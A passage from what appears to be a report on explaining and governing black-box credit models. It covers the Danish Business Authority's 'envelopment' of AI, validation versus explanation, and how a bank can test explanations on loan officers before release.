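Keeping records also has drawbacks. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that storage is expensive and that privacy law generally requires organisations to delete personal data as soon as they no longer need it. Airport gates that use face recognition should generally store no personal data, so a rejected traveller may never find out why, and auditors can't easily check whether the gates reject people with darker skin more often. A bank has a stronger case for keeping its records, at least until the deadline for challenging a decision has passed.

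### Limiting a black box

An organisation can also restrict what a black-box model does, so that less depends on explaining it. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, studied this approach at the Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 employees that keeps the register of Danish companies. They interviewed data scientists and case workers between 2018 and 2020 and examined eight AI projects. The term "envelopment" comes from robotics, where a factory marks out the space a robot arm can reach and keeps people out of it. The robot can't recognise people, but they are safe as long as they stay outside that space.

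One of the agency's neural networks checked whether companies had signed their documents. When an outside evaluator showed it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the picture as a signed document. The agency added a filter that rejects any image that isn't a document, and didn't try to explain the mistake in terms of the network's parameters.

The agency limited its models in several other ways too, and a bank could adapt most of them.

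| What is limited | Danish Business Authority | Possible equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Each model does one small, well-defined job | The model scores only consumer loans below a set amount |
| Training data | Models learn only when staff retrain them, never on their own from new cases | Staff review new loan data before each retraining |
| Inputs | A filter removes unsuitable images, and software rotates badly angled identity photos | The model scores only applications with verified income and values like those in its training data |
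| Outputs | A case worker checks every suggestion, and can change some models' thresholds or switch a model off | The model can approve a loan or refer it to an officer, but never refuse it |

Limiting the training data has a drawback, because the model does not adapt as the world changes. One case worker recalled a wave of fraud involving bakeries. Looking for bakeries no longer made sense, because the businesses had moved on to selling flowers or making computers. The agency therefore had to bring data scientists and case workers together regularly to decide when to retrain the model. One case worker said taking part in the training had also improved their understanding of the model.

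The signature check suits this approach because a person can verify the answer at a glance. If a company asks why the agency rejected its document, the case worker can look at the page and reply that the signature is missing. That is a good reason for the rejection, however the network reached its answer. A person can't verify a lending decision so easily, so reviewing the output gives much less protection in lending.

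If the model could approve applicants or refer them to an officer, but never refuse them, an officer would at least have to give reasons for every refusal. But if officers refused nearly everyone the model referred, the bank would still have to explain the score.

Limits on inputs may be more useful to a bank than explanations. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper for managers, describes an Australian system that calculated how much welfare recipients owed the government. The algorithm was simple enough to explain, but it combined two incompatible sources of data and got the debts wrong. Neither government workers nor recipients knew about the mismatch, so they found it hard to prove the mistakes. A check on the inputs could have prevented the problem, which an explanation of the formula would not have revealed.

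Asatiani and colleagues advise organisations to look hard for an interpretable model before settling for limits on a black box. They describe how one public agency used such limits, but they did not measure how many errors the limits prevented or follow the long-term effects. The agency also had staff to check every suggestion. For organisations that can't provide strict oversight, Herrmann describes the alternative of using only AI that has proved highly reliable.

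### Whether validation can replace explanation

Some critics think organisations should focus on proving that AI is reliable and give up on explaining it to users. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, compare AI with medicines. Patients take drugs whose mechanism nobody knows because trials have shown that the drugs work, and researchers keep monitoring them after approval. Rozario and Čevora argue that rigorous validation can give people reason to trust AI in the same way, especially if the developer discloses the code and training data so that outsiders can repeat the tests.

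Consultants also report from their own projects that some clients preferred the simple output of an explanation method to the model itself, partly because it confirmed what they already believed, even though it was much less accurate. Other clients mistook correlations for causes. These anecdotes fit the experiments in which explanations made people more confident without improving their judgement.

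The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi has made a similar case about medicine. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, mentions an experiment in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see the model's formula. Ghassemi concluded that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data did not include patients like theirs, and that explanations are better suited to auditing. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), a 2021 paper by Ghassemi and colleagues argues that explanations can help people assess a model in general but not a single prediction, because users often can't tell whether the explanation of one case is sensible and fall back on intuition.

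Validation has a clear advantage for managers and supervisors because it measures whether the model works. Suppose a credit model predicts 80 defaults among 2,000 loans. If the model is right and borrowers default independently, the actual number will usually fall between about 63 and 97. If 110 borrowers default, the bank should investigate, even if the SHAP charts look convincing. The bank has to repeat this check regularly and for different groups of borrowers, since a model that worked in one region or year can fail in another.

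But good average performance doesn't give an applicant a reason for a particular refusal. Suppose faulty records cause a bank's model to wrongly refuse 20 of 10,000 applicants. The model's accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, which a validator may never notice. Each of the 20 could find the mistake if the bank told them which debt had counted against them. Telling them that the model is right 90% of the time would not help them find the mistake or prove that the model was wrong about them.

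The comparison with medicine is also weaker for lending. A drug trial records what happens to patients who don't get the drug as well as those who do, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Cinà and colleagues argue that organisations need not choose between validating a model and explaining it, and that thorough validation should be the default in any case. They accept that explanations of medical images are hard to judge, because a doctor might see a kidney in a highlighted area when the model used some other feature of it. Explanations based on health records are easier to judge because the entries have a clear meaning. If an explanation names a patient's glucose level, a doctor can compare it with other test results and consider whether the prediction makes sense. Loan applications are more like health records than images in this respect. Explanations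 can also save money on validation, since a team can discard an implausible model before paying for a full trial.

The critics are right that a bank shouldn't use explanations as evidence that its model is accurate. But their argument is much weaker against explanations that let someone check the facts of a case, something validation can't do.

### Testing an explanation before release

A bank can measure whether an explanation helps people do this. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial on medical AI, recommends that researchers first name the user, the task and the decision the explanation should support. They should then compare people's performance with and without the explanation while keeping the AI's predictions the same. They should ask for people's opinions, but also measure how many errors people catch, whether they accept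 correct advice and reject incorrect advice, and how much time and effort this takes.

For a bank, this means testing explanations meant for loan officers on loan officers, with realistic files and the time they would have on a normal day. Some of the scores must be wrong, or the test will reward officers for agreeing with every score. It is better to plant faults that a careful officer could find, such as a debt entered twice or an income that doesn't match the payslip, than to pick past loans that defaulted and treat their scores as wrong. Even if the model is perfect, about one in twenty borrowers with a 5% risk will default.

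The test also needs to include enough wrong scores. Suppose officers without explanations override 40% of them, and the bank wants to know whether explanations raise this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the bank needs about 385 decisions on wrong scores in each group. With 20 officers in each group, that is about 20 wrong scores per officer. If a quarter of all scores in the test are wrong, each officer has to judge 80 applications, which takes four hours at three minutes each. At €60 an hour, the 40 officers' time would cost €9,600, far less than the €150,000 for validation in the lending example. The bank would need somewhat more decisions than this, because decisions by the same officer tend to be alike.

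The bank should also show officers some wrong explanations. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which lay people based their trust on how faithful an explanation was to the model, while experts based it on how well the explanation matched what they already believed. The bank could therefore include a false reason that sounds plausible to a lender and a true one that sounds odd. If officers accept the first and reject the second, they need different explanations or better training before the bank relies on their judgement.

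Explanations for other readers need different tests. The bank can give a refusal letter to people similar to its applicants, ask what they would change before applying again, and run the model on the changed application. It can give validators the documentation for a model that secretly uses a forbidden input and see whether they find that input.

The bank should decide before the test which results would stop the release, such as officers with explanations overriding fewer wrong scores than officers without them. Otherwise it may be tempted to release a popular explanation that does harm. Even a good result may overstate the benefit, since officers who know they are in a test tend to be more alert, and in daily work they will see far fewer planted mistakes. The bank can check this by slipping a few test files into the normal workload after release, as long as no real applicant's decision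 depends on them.
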